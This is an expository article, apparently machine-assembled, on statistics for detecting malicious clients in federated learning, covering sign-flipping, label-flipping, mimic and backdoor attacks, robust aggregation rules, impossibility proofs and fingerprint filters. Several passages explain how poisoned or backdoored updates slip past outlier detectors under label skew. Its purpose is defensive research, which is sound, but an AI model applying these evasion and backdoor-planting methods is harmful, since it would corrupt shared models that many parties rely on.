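# Statistics of client updates that stay the same across different honest clients but change under attack in federated learning

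## How honest and malicious client updates come to look alike

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without the data leaving them. A central server coordinates the training and combines the clients' updates, but it has no access to their data, so it cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly. A dishonest client can wreck the shared model or plant hidden behaviour in it. One family of defences computes a few statistics from each client's update and rejects clients whose statistics fall outside the range expected of honest ones. This works only if honest clients share such a range, which is doubtful when some of them have unusual data.

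### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022), a paper on defending federated learning when clients hold different classes of data, describes the simplest version, in which the server sends the current model parameters to every client. Each honest client uses its own data to compute a gradient, the vector of slopes of its average error with respect to each parameter, and sends it back. The server combines the gradients, most simply by averaging them, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the result. In another common version, clients first take several training steps and then send the difference between their new and old parameters. The word "update" covers both kinds of vector.

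The server receives one vector per client per round, with one entry for each model parameter, from thousands in a toy model to billions in a large one. The client sends no labels, class counts, or evidence that it ran the prescribed training. Some systems also hide the individual vectors using secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only the combined result. A detector that scores clients one by one cannot work in these systems without additional mechanisms.

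A malicious client, often called "Byzantine" in the literature, departs from the protocol. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) makes the common assumptions that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, that they can send any vector, and that they know every honest update. The last assumption is generous to the attacker, but a defence that works under it does not depend on keeping those updates secret.

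### Three kinds of attack

A malicious client can corrupt the update itself. The crudest way is sign flipping, where the client multiplies its honest update by −1 and pushes the model backwards. In a subtler attack, called "A Little Is Enough", the attackers place their values between the honest average and the honest outliers, so that some honest clients look more extreme than they do. In the mimic attack, they copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much weight. Erbani and colleagues tested a version that copies an outlying honest client with many honest neighbours. Against aggregation rules with no special provision for uneven data, it often did more damage than any other attack they tried.

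In a label-flipping attack, a malicious client changes the labels in its training data, for example by marking pictures of threes as eights. It then trains as instructed, so its update is a correctly computed gradient on mislabeled data.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The malicious client trains the model to act normally on ordinary inputs and to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. The usual measure of a backdoor's effectiveness is the attack success rate, which *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) defines as the share of poisoned test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. This rate can be close to 100% while accuracy on clean inputs stays normal, so monitoring accuracy does not protect against backdoors.

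### Why label skew spreads honest updates

Clients' data can differ in the inputs, the labels, the relation between the two, and the volume (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*). Data that differ in these ways are called heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Most experiments on detection use label skew, where clients hold different proportions of the classes but a given class looks the same at every client. A hospital that specialises in one disease is an example if its scans of that disease resemble those from other hospitals.

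Researchers usually create label skew by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among clients. In the procedure that Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, the experimenter draws the clients' shares of each class separately from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates proportions that add up to one. With five clients, the draw for one class might be 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3%, so the second client gets about half of that class and the fifth gets almost none. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter α makes the skew stronger. Published values run from 0.01, where the skew is extreme, to 10,000, where clients are practically identical, and 0.5 counts as moderate. Dang and colleagues describe a slightly different convention, in which the experimenter draws the class proportions of each client instead. Only the first convention automatically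 gives clients different amounts of data as well, so equal values of α in two papers need not mean equal difficulty.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a fixed α mostly varies the label proportions across clients. It doesn't reproduce a real deployment's mix of a few very large clients and many tiny ones, or clients that join and leave. They prefer natural splits such as FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each writer is one client, so clients differ in handwriting as well as in label proportions.

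The effect of label skew on updates comes out of a short calculation. A client's error is an average over its examples, so its gradient is an average of per-example gradients. Group the examples by class. The gradient is then the sum, over classes, of the client's share of that class times the mean gradient of its examples in that class. Up to here this is bookkeeping and holds exactly. Now suppose that every client's examples of class c come from the same source and that there are enough of them. Each client's mean gradient for class c will then lie close to one common vector μ(c), and for a client with class shares p(1), …, p(C) the update g is

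g ≈ p(1)·μ(1) + p(2)·μ(2) + … + p(C)·μ(C).

Bao and He prove the exact version for expected gradients, and Erbani and colleagues derive the approximation for finite datasets. The class gradients μ(c) depend on the current model, which all clients share, and only the weights differ between clients. More data per client shrinks the sampling noise around each client's expected update but does not remove the differences between the expected updates. The formula does not hold if handwriting differs between clients, because there is then no common μ(c), or if clients take many local steps, because each soon computes gradients at its own model.

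The distance between honest updates depends on how much the class gradients differ, and they can differ a lot. Erbani and colleagues trained a small network on the Iris dataset, whose classes are three species of flower, and tracked the angles between the class gradients. The angles often exceeded 90 degrees, and the gradients for two of the species at times pointed in nearly opposite directions.

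Suppose a model has two parameters and two classes, A and B, with class gradients μ(A) = (1, 0.2) and μ(B) = (−1, 0.2). The gradients conflict on the first parameter and agree on the second. One honest client has 90% class A and 10% class B, so its update is 0.9·(1, 0.2) + 0.1·(−1, 0.2) = (0.8, 0.2). Another has the proportions reversed and sends (−0.8, 0.2). Their average is (0, 0.2), which is also what a client with a 50/50 mix would send. Suppose attackers who flip the signs of their updates then join these clients.

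| Client | Update | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 90% A and 10% B | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Honest, 10% A and 90% B | (−0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Sign flipper with 50/50 data | (0, −0.2) | 0.40 |
| Sign flipper with 90% A and 10% B | (−0.8, −0.2) | 0.89 |

The sign flipper with balanced data is half as far from the average as either honest client, so a rule that discards outliers would discard both honest clients before it. The other sign flipper is farther out, but it is the closest client to the honest client with 90% of class B. Those two are 0.4 apart, while the two honest clients are 1.6 apart.

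Label flipping can produce the same update as sign flipping. While a two-class logistic model still gives every input a probability of one half, as it does when all its parameters are zero, swapping an example's label exactly reverses its gradient, so a client that swaps all its labels reverses its whole update.

In larger models the spread grows quickly as α falls. Erbani and colleagues measured the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean in runs with 17 clients, two of them malicious. With robust aggregation and no other defence, this figure rose from 1.81 at α = 3 to 8.56 at α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and from 0.1 to 4.46 on MNIST (handwritten digits). The attack on the shared model may account for some of the rise, but most of it seems to come from the label mix, since the MNIST figure dropped from 4.46 to 0.07 when honest clients reweighted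 their examples to imitate a common mix.

### What the spread does to defences

Robust aggregation combines updates so that a minority of bad ones has limited effect, without having to identify which ones are bad. Krum uses only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. FLAME, a defence against backdoors, groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, shortens any remaining ones that are too long, and adds noise to the result. Dang and colleagues point out that such rules assume honest updates lie fairly close together.

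When honest updates do not form a single group, robust aggregation rules can harm the model even with no attacker present. Bao and He describe honest clients that form two clusters, one per class. Krum-like rules keep choosing the larger cluster, so the model ends up assigning every input to that cluster's class.

For methods that do identify malicious clients, the basic measure is the false positive rate, the share of honest updates that the detector rejects. The miss rate is the share of malicious updates that it accepts, and the true positive rate is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of rejected updates that were malicious, and it depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and both error rates are 7%. The detector then rejects on average 9.3 malicious clients and 6.3 honest ones, so its precision is about 60%.

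Published false positive rates under skew are often far above 7%. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes a backdoor defence, reports that at α = 0.5 FLAME caught most attackers but had a false positive rate above 48%. The rate for Snowball, another filter, was above 87%. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* reports a rate of up to 38% for FLAME. Both papers propose rivals to FLAME and may not have tuned it to its advantage, but both report high false positive rates for it under skew.

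*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem for the filter it proposes. When data skew increased from α = 0.5 to α = 0.1, the share of honest updates the filter kept fell from 90.3% to 76.9%, and the share of malicious updates it let through rose from 4.2% to 11.5%. Both kinds of error increased, as one would expect if honest and malicious updates had come to overlap. If the filter had only become stricter, it would have let through fewer malicious updates.

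Stronger skew does not always help the attacker. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a detector that needs honest clients to form a compact majority, and the paper's main theory does not cover strong skew. Yet in one test, at α = 0.3, honest and malicious clients became somewhat easier to separate again. The attack kept its raw updates close to honest ones, but under that much skew they could stay close and still look less like the honest majority after compression.

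Many detectors judge a client update by how far its statistic lies from the median, measured in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of all the values' distances from their median. For example, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have median 3 and MAD 1, so the last value lies 97 MADs from the median. It lies only two standard deviations from the mean, because it inflates the standard deviation. With the MAD, a few extreme attackers can't hide by inflating the measure of spread.

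Differences among honest clients can hide malicious updates by widening the spread against which a detector judges deviations. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) tests a MAD-based detector on clients that learn to recognise fake GPS signals. With identically distributed data, the detector flagged every compromised client in every round. When the share of fake signals varied across clients from 0.19 to 0.59, it flagged 8%, and when the share varied from 0.12 to 0.72, it flagged none. Honest clients responded more differently from one another, which increased the MAD, so the same absolute deviation was smaller relative to the MAD.

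### The two requirements, stated formally

Let D be the distribution of a client's data. The server does not know D and does not need to learn it. D is a nuisance parameter, meaning that it affects the observations but is not itself of interest. For a fixed current shared model, let S be a summary statistic that turns an update into one or a few numbers. Let H(D) be the probability distribution of S for an honest client whose data follow D, and let M(D) be the distribution of S when a client whose data also follow D carries out a given attack.

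Comparing laws takes a measure of distance. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 when the laws coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The two requirements are then:

- Invariance: TV(H(D), H(D′)) ≤ ε for any two honest data distributions D and D′.
- Sensitivity: TV(H(D), M(D)) ≥ δ for every honest data distribution D.

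A good statistic has ε near 0 and δ near 1. Either is easy to achieve alone. A constant statistic, such as S = 7, has ε = 0 but also δ = 0, so it is invariant but can't distinguish malicious updates from honest ones. The raw update has the largest possible δ, but under strong skew its ε is close to 1 because the honest clients in the table would rarely send overlapping vectors. Invariance also depends on the set of honest distributions considered. A statistic that stays the same under label skew may change when clients' handwriting differs. If S compares a client with the others in its round, both requirements must hold for any set of other clients.

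The distance between two laws limits every detector. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, quote the standard bound, which in the present terms reads

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(H, M).

To prove this, let R be the set of values at which the detector rejects. The false positive rate is H(R) and the miss rate is 1 − M(R), so their sum is 1 − (M(R) − H(R)). The difference M(R) − H(R) is at most the total variation distance between H and M.

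Suppose that S is normally distributed with the same spread for honest and malicious clients, and that the attack shifts its average. Dong and colleagues calculate that a detector can keep both error rates to about 7% if the shift is three standard deviations, and to about 0.1% if it is six. If differences between clients triple the spread while the attack stays the same, a shift of three standard deviations becomes a shift of one, and the best balanced detector makes each error about 31% of the time.

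Summarising an update can never increase the distance. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, treats this as one case of the data-processing inequality, under which processing an observation cannot add information about its origin. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Any event about S is also an event about the full update, namely the set of all updates whose summary falls in the given range. The maximum for the full update is therefore taken over every event available for S, and usually more, so it is at least as large.

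Summarising can still help, because the inequality concerns one known honest law and one known malicious law, and the server knows neither. It must apply a single rule to a whole family of honest laws, one for each D. A summary is useful if it brings the honest laws together much more than it brings the malicious law towards them. Because the rejection region R is an event, its probability differs by at most ε between any two honest clients. A threshold that gives 5% false positives on one honest population therefore gives at most 5% plus ε on any other.

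Total variation obeys the triangle inequality (*Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding*, 2025), so the two requirements together imply that the law of an attacker with data D′ lies at least δ − ε from the law of an honest client with data D. If ε is as large as δ, this bound guarantees nothing, and an attacker may look exactly like an honest client with different data. Even when δ − ε is large, a single threshold on S can fail, because an attack may raise S for some clients and lower it for others.

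### Which changes leave the statistic unchanged?

The probability distributions of updates are hard to write down for a real network. A quicker way to test a candidate statistic is to check which changes to an update leave it the same. Rotating the update or flipping its sign doesn't change its length, and scaling it by a positive factor doesn't change its angle to a fixed direction. At the extremes, the raw update is altered by every change and a constant by none. A statistic with both invariance and sensitivity should stay the same under the changes that come from honest differences in data, but not under the changes an attacker wants to make.

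In the table, the length of the update varies across honest clients and doesn't change when an attacker flips the signs. It is 0.2 for an honest client with a 50/50 mix, but about 0.82 for both the honest client with 90% of class A and the attacker who flips that client's signs. The second coordinate does better. It equals 0.2 for every honest client, whatever the mix, and −0.2 for both sign flippers. It is the same for all honest clients because the class gradients agree on that coordinate and the class shares always add up to one. Methods that use the class-mixture formula rely on the same fact. But changing the first coordinate doesn't affect this statistic, so an attacker could send (50, 0.2) and pass. The server would also have to know on which coordinate the classes agree.

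Some changes to an update can have either an honest or a malicious cause. A shift along the first coordinate may come from a client that has many examples of class A, or from an attacker who wants the model to favour class A. If the resulting vectors are the same, every statistic has the same value for both. The proofs that no detector can succeed in general start from such changes.

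## The case that no such statistic exists in general

Suppose one client sends an update unlike all the others. The server should ignore the update if the client is malicious, but if the client is honest and has rare data, as the only hospital that treats a certain disease would, the update may be among the most useful of the round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, argue that the server cannot tell these two cases apart, and formalize the argument as a theorem.

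### Two worlds with identical updates

The proof constructs two situations, or worlds, in which the server receives the same updates but should give different answers. Suppose there are ten clients and a model with a single parameter x, which starts at 0. Let δ be the fraction of clients that may be malicious, here 0.2. (The previous section used δ for sensitivity, but this usage follows the literature on lower bounds.) Let ζ² be the maximum heterogeneity allowed, measured as the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean, and set ζ = 1.

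Eight clients have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at 0. The other two have the loss x²/2 − 2.236x, which is lowest at 2.236. Each client sends the negative gradient of its loss, so at the starting point, x = 0, eight clients send 0 and two send 2.236.

In the first world, all ten clients are honest. The mean update is 0.2 · 2.236 = 0.447, and the average loss is lowest at x = 0.447. The heterogeneity is 0.8, within the limit of 1. In the second world, the two odd clients are malicious and behave as if they had that loss. The honest clients agree exactly, and the correct answer is x = 0.

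The server's output x can't depend on which world it is in. The slope of the average honest loss at x is x − 0.447 in the first world and x in the second. Halfway between the two minimizers, at x = 0.224, the squared slope is 0.05 in both worlds, and any other x makes it larger in one of them. Choosing x at random doesn't help, because the average of the two squared slopes is at least 0.05 for every x. In general, the odd clients send ζ/√δ, the mean in the first world is ζ√δ, and the larger squared slope is at least (ζ√δ/2)² = δζ²/4.

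Karimireddy and colleagues also give a version for the excess loss. In their proof they calculate this loss as δζ²/(4μ), where μ is the curvature of the losses, but their loss functions give only half of that, δζ²/(8μ). The error doesn't affect the theorem, which holds only up to a constant factor.

The malicious clients can imitate honest ones in every round, so longer training does not lower the bound. No choice of statistic lowers it either, because every statistic of the updates has the same value in both worlds, even one that compares clients with each other. A detector that rejects the odd clients with probability r wrongly rejects them with probability r in the first world and wrongly accepts them with probability 1 − r in the second. The two error probabilities add up to 1, the same as for random guessing.

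Karimireddy and colleagues tested the mimic attack by having 5 of 25 clients copy an honest client while training on MNIST, with the honest data split by class. Accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median (the median of each parameter separately) and 79% with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates). Plain averaging reached 93%, about the same as with identically distributed data, so the attack reduced accuracy mainly through its effect on the defences.

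### How many attackers a server can withstand

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, sharpen the bound by placing malicious clients in both worlds. Suppose again that two of ten clients send an odd value. They are malicious in one world, but in the other they are honest and two of the eight ordinary-looking clients are malicious. In that second world, the odd clients make up a quarter of the honest clients rather than a fifth. Under the same limit on heterogeneity, they can send up to 2.309, which moves the honest mean to 0.577 and raises the bound from 0.05 to 0.083. With f malicious clients out of n, and G replacing ζ, the bound is G²/4 · f/(n − 2f), which grows without limit as f approaches half of n.

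They also object to the fixed limit on heterogeneity, which fails even in simple problems. In their example, two honest clients hold one data point each and fit a line by least squares. At parameter θ their gradients are θ and 0, so the average squared distance from the mean is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. A more realistic condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, lets the spread grow with the mean gradient ḡ:

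average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over honest clients i ≤ G² + B²·‖ḡ‖².

The condition must hold for every value of the model's parameters. The least-squares example satisfies it with G = 0 and B = 1, because ḡ = θ/2. At the best shared model ḡ is zero, so G measures the disagreement that remains there. B measures how fast disagreement may grow as the parameters move away from that model.

Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give any guarantee unless the malicious fraction f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). This threshold is called the breakdown point. Below it, the squared gradient of the average honest loss can still be as large as G²/4 · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), whatever the algorithm. For ten clients, two of them malicious, and G = 1, the formulas give these values:

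| B² | Malicious fraction must stay below | Lower bound on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.125 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20% | no limit |

The proof uses three groups of clients. One group of f clients has losses minimized at a distant point z, and another group of f has losses minimized at 0. The remaining n − 2f clients have almost flat losses, so their updates give little indication of where the model should go. One of the two groups of f may be malicious, and the server doesn't know which. Since these groups are the same size and the majority's updates barely favor either one, moving z farther away makes the error arbitrarily large. A large B permits this construction because it allows honest gradients of very different sizes. With a smaller B, the majority's losses cannot be so flat, and their gradients keep the model from moving far.

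An experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. Ten honest clients held one MNIST digit each and trained a logistic regression, while between one and nine malicious clients flipped the signs of their updates. All four robust rules tested failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. That is far below one half, the only limit given by earlier theory. The experiment does not establish that B² was 2, because B is hard to measure and the researchers estimated it with a heuristic.

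Two newer papers also prove that the error has a floor. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, split the training error into a part that vanishes with more computation and a part that remains. They prove lower bounds on both, for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and for non-convex ones, such as those of neural networks. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, express the remaining part through the robustness coefficient κ of the aggregation rule. A rule has coefficient κ if its squared error is never more than κ times the average squared spread of the honest updates, and no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). For gradient descent with random batches of data, an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is unavoidable. With the smallest possible κ, this becomes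 the earlier expression, fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). Clients can reduce the error due to random batches by sending running averages of their gradients, but this doesn't remove the error due to heterogeneity.

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) adds a privacy requirement that no single client's whole dataset may affect the result much. Because its lower bound allows arbitrary data, the bound does not depend on the number of examples per client.

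### Malicious updates that come from correct training

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) show in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, for a class of convex problems, an attacker can do as much harm by training correctly on fabricated data as by sending arbitrary vectors. For these problems, a server therefore cannot count on attackers sending vectors that no dataset would produce.

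The theorem applies to personalised federated learning, where each client has its own model and a penalty on the distance between that model and a shared one keeps them close. The attacker wants to bring the shared model to a chosen target. If it can do so by sending made-up gradients that converge, then there is also a dataset that brings the shared model as close to the target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

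The proof first replaces the made-up gradients with a made-up personal model, chosen so that its penalty has the same gradient in the limit. To replace that model with data, the attacker draws many inputs, labels them with the model and trains on them as instructed. The theorem assumes that a client with enough data recovers the model that produced its labels, and the paper proves this for linear and logistic regression. The attacker's personal model therefore ends up close to the made-up one and has nearly the same effect on the shared model. For linear regression a single data point is enough, though it has to be extreme when there are many clients. The attacker can also spread the effect over many points of ordinary size.

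Such an attacker could hand over its entire dataset and prove that it performed every computation correctly. Limits proved for arbitrary vectors now also apply to poisoned data. With F malicious clients out of N, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model stays closer to the average honest model than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest models. If two of ten clients are malicious, that factor is a quarter.

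The equivalence does not extend to training whole deep networks. Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, so data do not identify a unique setting. The theory covers at most the last layer, with the other layers fixed, and only if the attacker can generate inputs that produce the internal features it needs. In deep networks, there may be harmful updates that no realistic dataset would produce, and a detector could look for those.

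### When flipped labels are honest labels

A label flipper also trains correctly on altered data, and here the impossibility follows directly from the two requirements for a good statistic. Let D be a client's data distribution, and let T(D) be the same distribution after relabelling, for example with threes and eights swapped. A flipper with data D does exactly what an honest client with data T(D) would do, so M(D) = H(T(D)) in the notation of the previous section.

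Suppose T(D) is also a distribution an honest client might have. Invariance then requires H(D) and H(T(D)) to lie within ε of each other, so H(D) and M(D) also lie within ε. If the statistic barely varies between honest clients, it therefore barely changes under the flipper's attack. The bound on detection errors implies that the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − ε, which is 95% when ε is 0.05.

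In the earlier example with two parameters, the second coordinate was 0.2 for every honest client and −0.2 for the sign flippers. It was the same across honest clients only because they all labelled their data by the same rule. Swapping the labels can reverse an update just as sign flipping does, so an honest client that used the opposite labels could also send −0.2.

Honest clients can safely be assumed to label a clear handwritten digit the same way, but in other applications they may disagree. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where sincere users disagree about which words are abusive. An attacker can always claim that its labels are its opinion, and a server that discards outliers may be discarding the views of a minority.

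*AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence against label flipping, describes a similar limit on detectors that rely on feedback reported by clients. It gives a condition under which a malicious client's report has the same distribution as an honest client's. When that condition holds, no detector that uses only the reports can do better than chance, so the defence must also observe what the client did.

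Any claim that a statistic works must therefore state what data honest clients may have. One common restriction is that clients share a labelling rule and differ only in their class proportions. Even then, distance from the mean can fail to distinguish an attacker from honest clients. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues trained models with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels. When each client held a single class, the attacker's gradient was about as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest gradient.

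### Limiting influence instead of finding culprits

Those who accept these arguments limit every client's influence instead of trying to detect attacks. In an experiment by Farhadkhani and colleagues, one attacker faced ten honest clients with 6,000 MNIST images each and aimed for a model that labels every digit as the next one. The attack succeeded when the penalty grew with the squared distance between models, which puts no limit on a client's influence, but failed when the penalty grew with the distance itself, which caps every client's influence.

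Existing robust rules can be inaccurate when honest updates differ. If about half of the honest clients send 1 and the others send −1, the true mean is near 0, but the median is 1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates at random, splits them into groups of s and averages each group, then applies Krum, a median or another robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, about half of the averages are 0, so their median is usually 0.

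Bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but one malicious client corrupts its whole group, so the malicious fraction can rise from δ to sδ. If s is as large as the robust rule can tolerate, the expected squared error for Krum and the geometric median is of order δ times the honest spread. This matches the lower bound in its dependence on δ and ζ. Krum's guarantee requires less than a quarter of inputs to be malicious, so with δ = 0.2 it permits only s = 1, which means no bucketing. The geometric median tolerates up to a half and permits s = 2. In the mimic experiment with s = 2, the geometric median improved from 79% to 91%, while Krum reached only 53%, up from 37%.

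Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids the random groups. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results. In the two-world example with f = 2, each client that sent 0 is averaged with seven others that also sent 0, so its mixed update is still 0. Each of the two clients that sent 2.236 is averaged with the other and six zeros, which reduces its update to 0.559.

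If the robust rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). If κ stays bounded, the final squared error is of order (f/n)·G², which matches the order of the lower bound, and the guarantee doesn't depend on a favorable shuffle. However, the constants are loose. With 4 malicious clients out of 17, the guaranteed coefficient is at least 2.46, while the theoretical minimum is 0.44.

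Allouah and colleagues tested both methods in that setting on MNIST, with strong label skew (α = 0.1) and five attacks. The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Averaging without any attackers reached 98% accuracy.

| Robust rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
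| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Mixing was clearly better in the worst case, but it still lost about 20 points of accuracy. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) proposes a rule whose remaining error is of order δG², which is again the best possible order.

Limiting influence also fails to protect honest clients with rare data. In the two-world example, mixing followed by a median returns 0. If the odd clients are honest, the correct answer is 0.447, and their data have no effect on the result even though the server never classified them as attackers.

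Plain averaging, with no defence added, is sometimes the best rule against label flipping. A flipper can't send arbitrary vectors, so its influence on the average is limited. Let A be the largest distance of a flipper's gradient from the honest mean, and ξ the largest distance of an honest one. Peng and colleagues prove that every algorithm that doesn't know which clients are honest can suffer a squared error of order δ² · min(A², ξ²). The factor is δ² rather than δ because ξ bounds the most extreme honest client instead of the average spread. When A is no larger than ξ, plain averaging attains this order. In their tests with one class per client, averaging was more accurate than all the robust rules on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the attack still did some harm. With identically distributed data, averaging was clearly the worst choice for a simple linear classifier on MNIST. It also gives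 no protection against a client that sends a huge made-up vector.

### How far the impossibility results reach

The lower bounds describe the worst case. The two-world argument works only if some honest clients are as extreme as the limit on heterogeneity allows, and a real population may contain none. The bounds also apply to the error of the combined model, which is weak evidence of how often a detector would misclassify typical clients.

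The same objection applies to the sceptics' remedy. A backdoor can leave the average honest loss almost unchanged, so a small error in the sense of these theorems does not rule one out. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate open problem. A server operator concerned about backdoors therefore still has a reason to look for a statistic that reveals them.

The bounds also weaken when one model can fit all honest clients' data. Every honest gradient is then zero at that model, so G = 0, and the permanent error disappears if the malicious fraction is small enough for the given B. Karimireddy and colleagues expect such a model to exist for networks with far more parameters than they need. As training proceeds, the honest updates become more similar and an attack stands out more.

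*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) shows that exact recovery is possible exactly when dropping up to f clients from any group of n − f honest clients leaves the group's set of best models unchanged. If dropping them can move the best models by up to ε, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, but one can guarantee an error of at most 2ε. Liu and colleagues are less hopeful than Karimireddy's group and consider exact recovery extremely difficult when clients' data differ.

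Large networks often fit all their training data, which supports the view that such a statistic exists. This argument fails in the content-moderation case, because no model can fit two honest clients that give the same input different labels. A network flexible enough to fit every honest client may also be able to learn a backdoor, in which case the honest clients' loss would be zero with or without the backdoor.

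Information from outside the updates can also resolve the ambiguity. In the two-world example, the server could use a representative sample of honest data to determine whether the right answer is 0 or 0.447. Ruan and colleagues note that their framework does not cover methods that score clients against clean data held by the server, which they consider often unavailable.

The most promising reply in defense of detection is that real heterogeneity has structure. In the earlier two-parameter example, the two-world argument works only along the first coordinate, where an unusual value may come from an unusual class mix. The second coordinate is the same for every honest client, so a detector can monitor it without contradicting any of the theorems. If an attacker stays within the honest range on the first coordinate, the server can only limit the attacker's influence there.

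## The case for statistics of a single update: size, sign, sparsity and layer shares

All honest clients in a round start from the same parameters, use the same network and follow the same training instructions; only their data differ. Their updates might therefore have similar properties, such as length and the share of the update in each layer, even when they point in different directions. A server could then check each update with a few simple numbers.

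*Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence for such an imprint. It plots the lengths of client updates for two image networks. The lengths are closer together for ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and shortcut connections between them, than for AlexNet, an older design with 7 layers. Shortening updates does little harm if their lengths are similar to begin with. When the researchers shortened every update to at most half the average length, ResNet-18 lost 0.1 points of accuracy on handwritten digits under label skew, while AlexNet lost 3.6.

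However, both networks' lengths varied more under label skew than with identically distributed data. Every client in the skewed digit data was equally skewed, with two common classes and eight rare ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much the length differs between a balanced client and a skewed one.

### TinyGuard's fingerprint

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026), in *TinyGuard*, combine many such numbers into what they call a fingerprint. For an update g with d entries, the server computes:

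- **Norms:** the L1 norm Σ|gⱼ|, the L2 norm √(Σgⱼ²), which is the ordinary length, and the largest absolute entry, max|gⱼ|.
- **Layer shares:** for each layer l, the length of that layer's part of the update divided by the length of the whole, ‖g⁽ˡ⁾‖₂ / ‖g‖₂.
- **Moments:** the mean μ = (1/d)·Σgⱼ, the variance σ² = (1/d)·Σ(gⱼ − μ)², and the skewness γ = (1/(dσ³))·Σ(gⱼ − μ)³, which measures how lopsided the entries are around their mean.
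- **Sparsity:** the fraction of entries with |gⱼ| < ε, where ε is a tiny number such as 10⁻⁶.
- **Top-k concentration:** the sum of the k largest absolute entries divided by the L1 norm.

Let φᵢ be the fingerprint of client i. The server takes the median of each component across clients, which gives a typical fingerprint φ̃, and measures each client's distance from it, sᵢ = ‖φᵢ − φ̃‖₂. It then expresses this distance in MADs:

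s̃ᵢ = (sᵢ − median(s)) / MAD(s).

The server rejects client i if its rescaled distance s̃ᵢ exceeds median(s̃) + λ·MAD(s̃), where λ is usually between 2 and 3, and averages the remaining updates. The rescaled distances always have median 0 and MAD 1, so the threshold equals λ.

These statistics are attractive mainly because they take little computation. The server handles each update separately, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients. Mahdavi and colleagues add that the filter behaves exactly like plain averaging when no attackers are present. That is doubtful at the usual thresholds, because if the distances follow a normal distribution, 2.5 MADs equal only 1.7 standard deviations, and the rule rejects about 5% of honest clients.

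### What a sign flip changes

A sign-flipping attacker sends −g instead of its honest update g. The absolute value of every coordinate stays the same, so the three norms, the layer shares, the sparsity and the top-k concentration don't change. The variance doesn't change either, because it depends on squared deviations from the mean. Only the mean and the skewness differ, and they merely change sign.

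These two components can expose a flipper only if their values for honest clients are consistently on one side of zero. If the median skewness is 0, an honest client at −0.04 and a flipper at 0.04 are equally far from the median.

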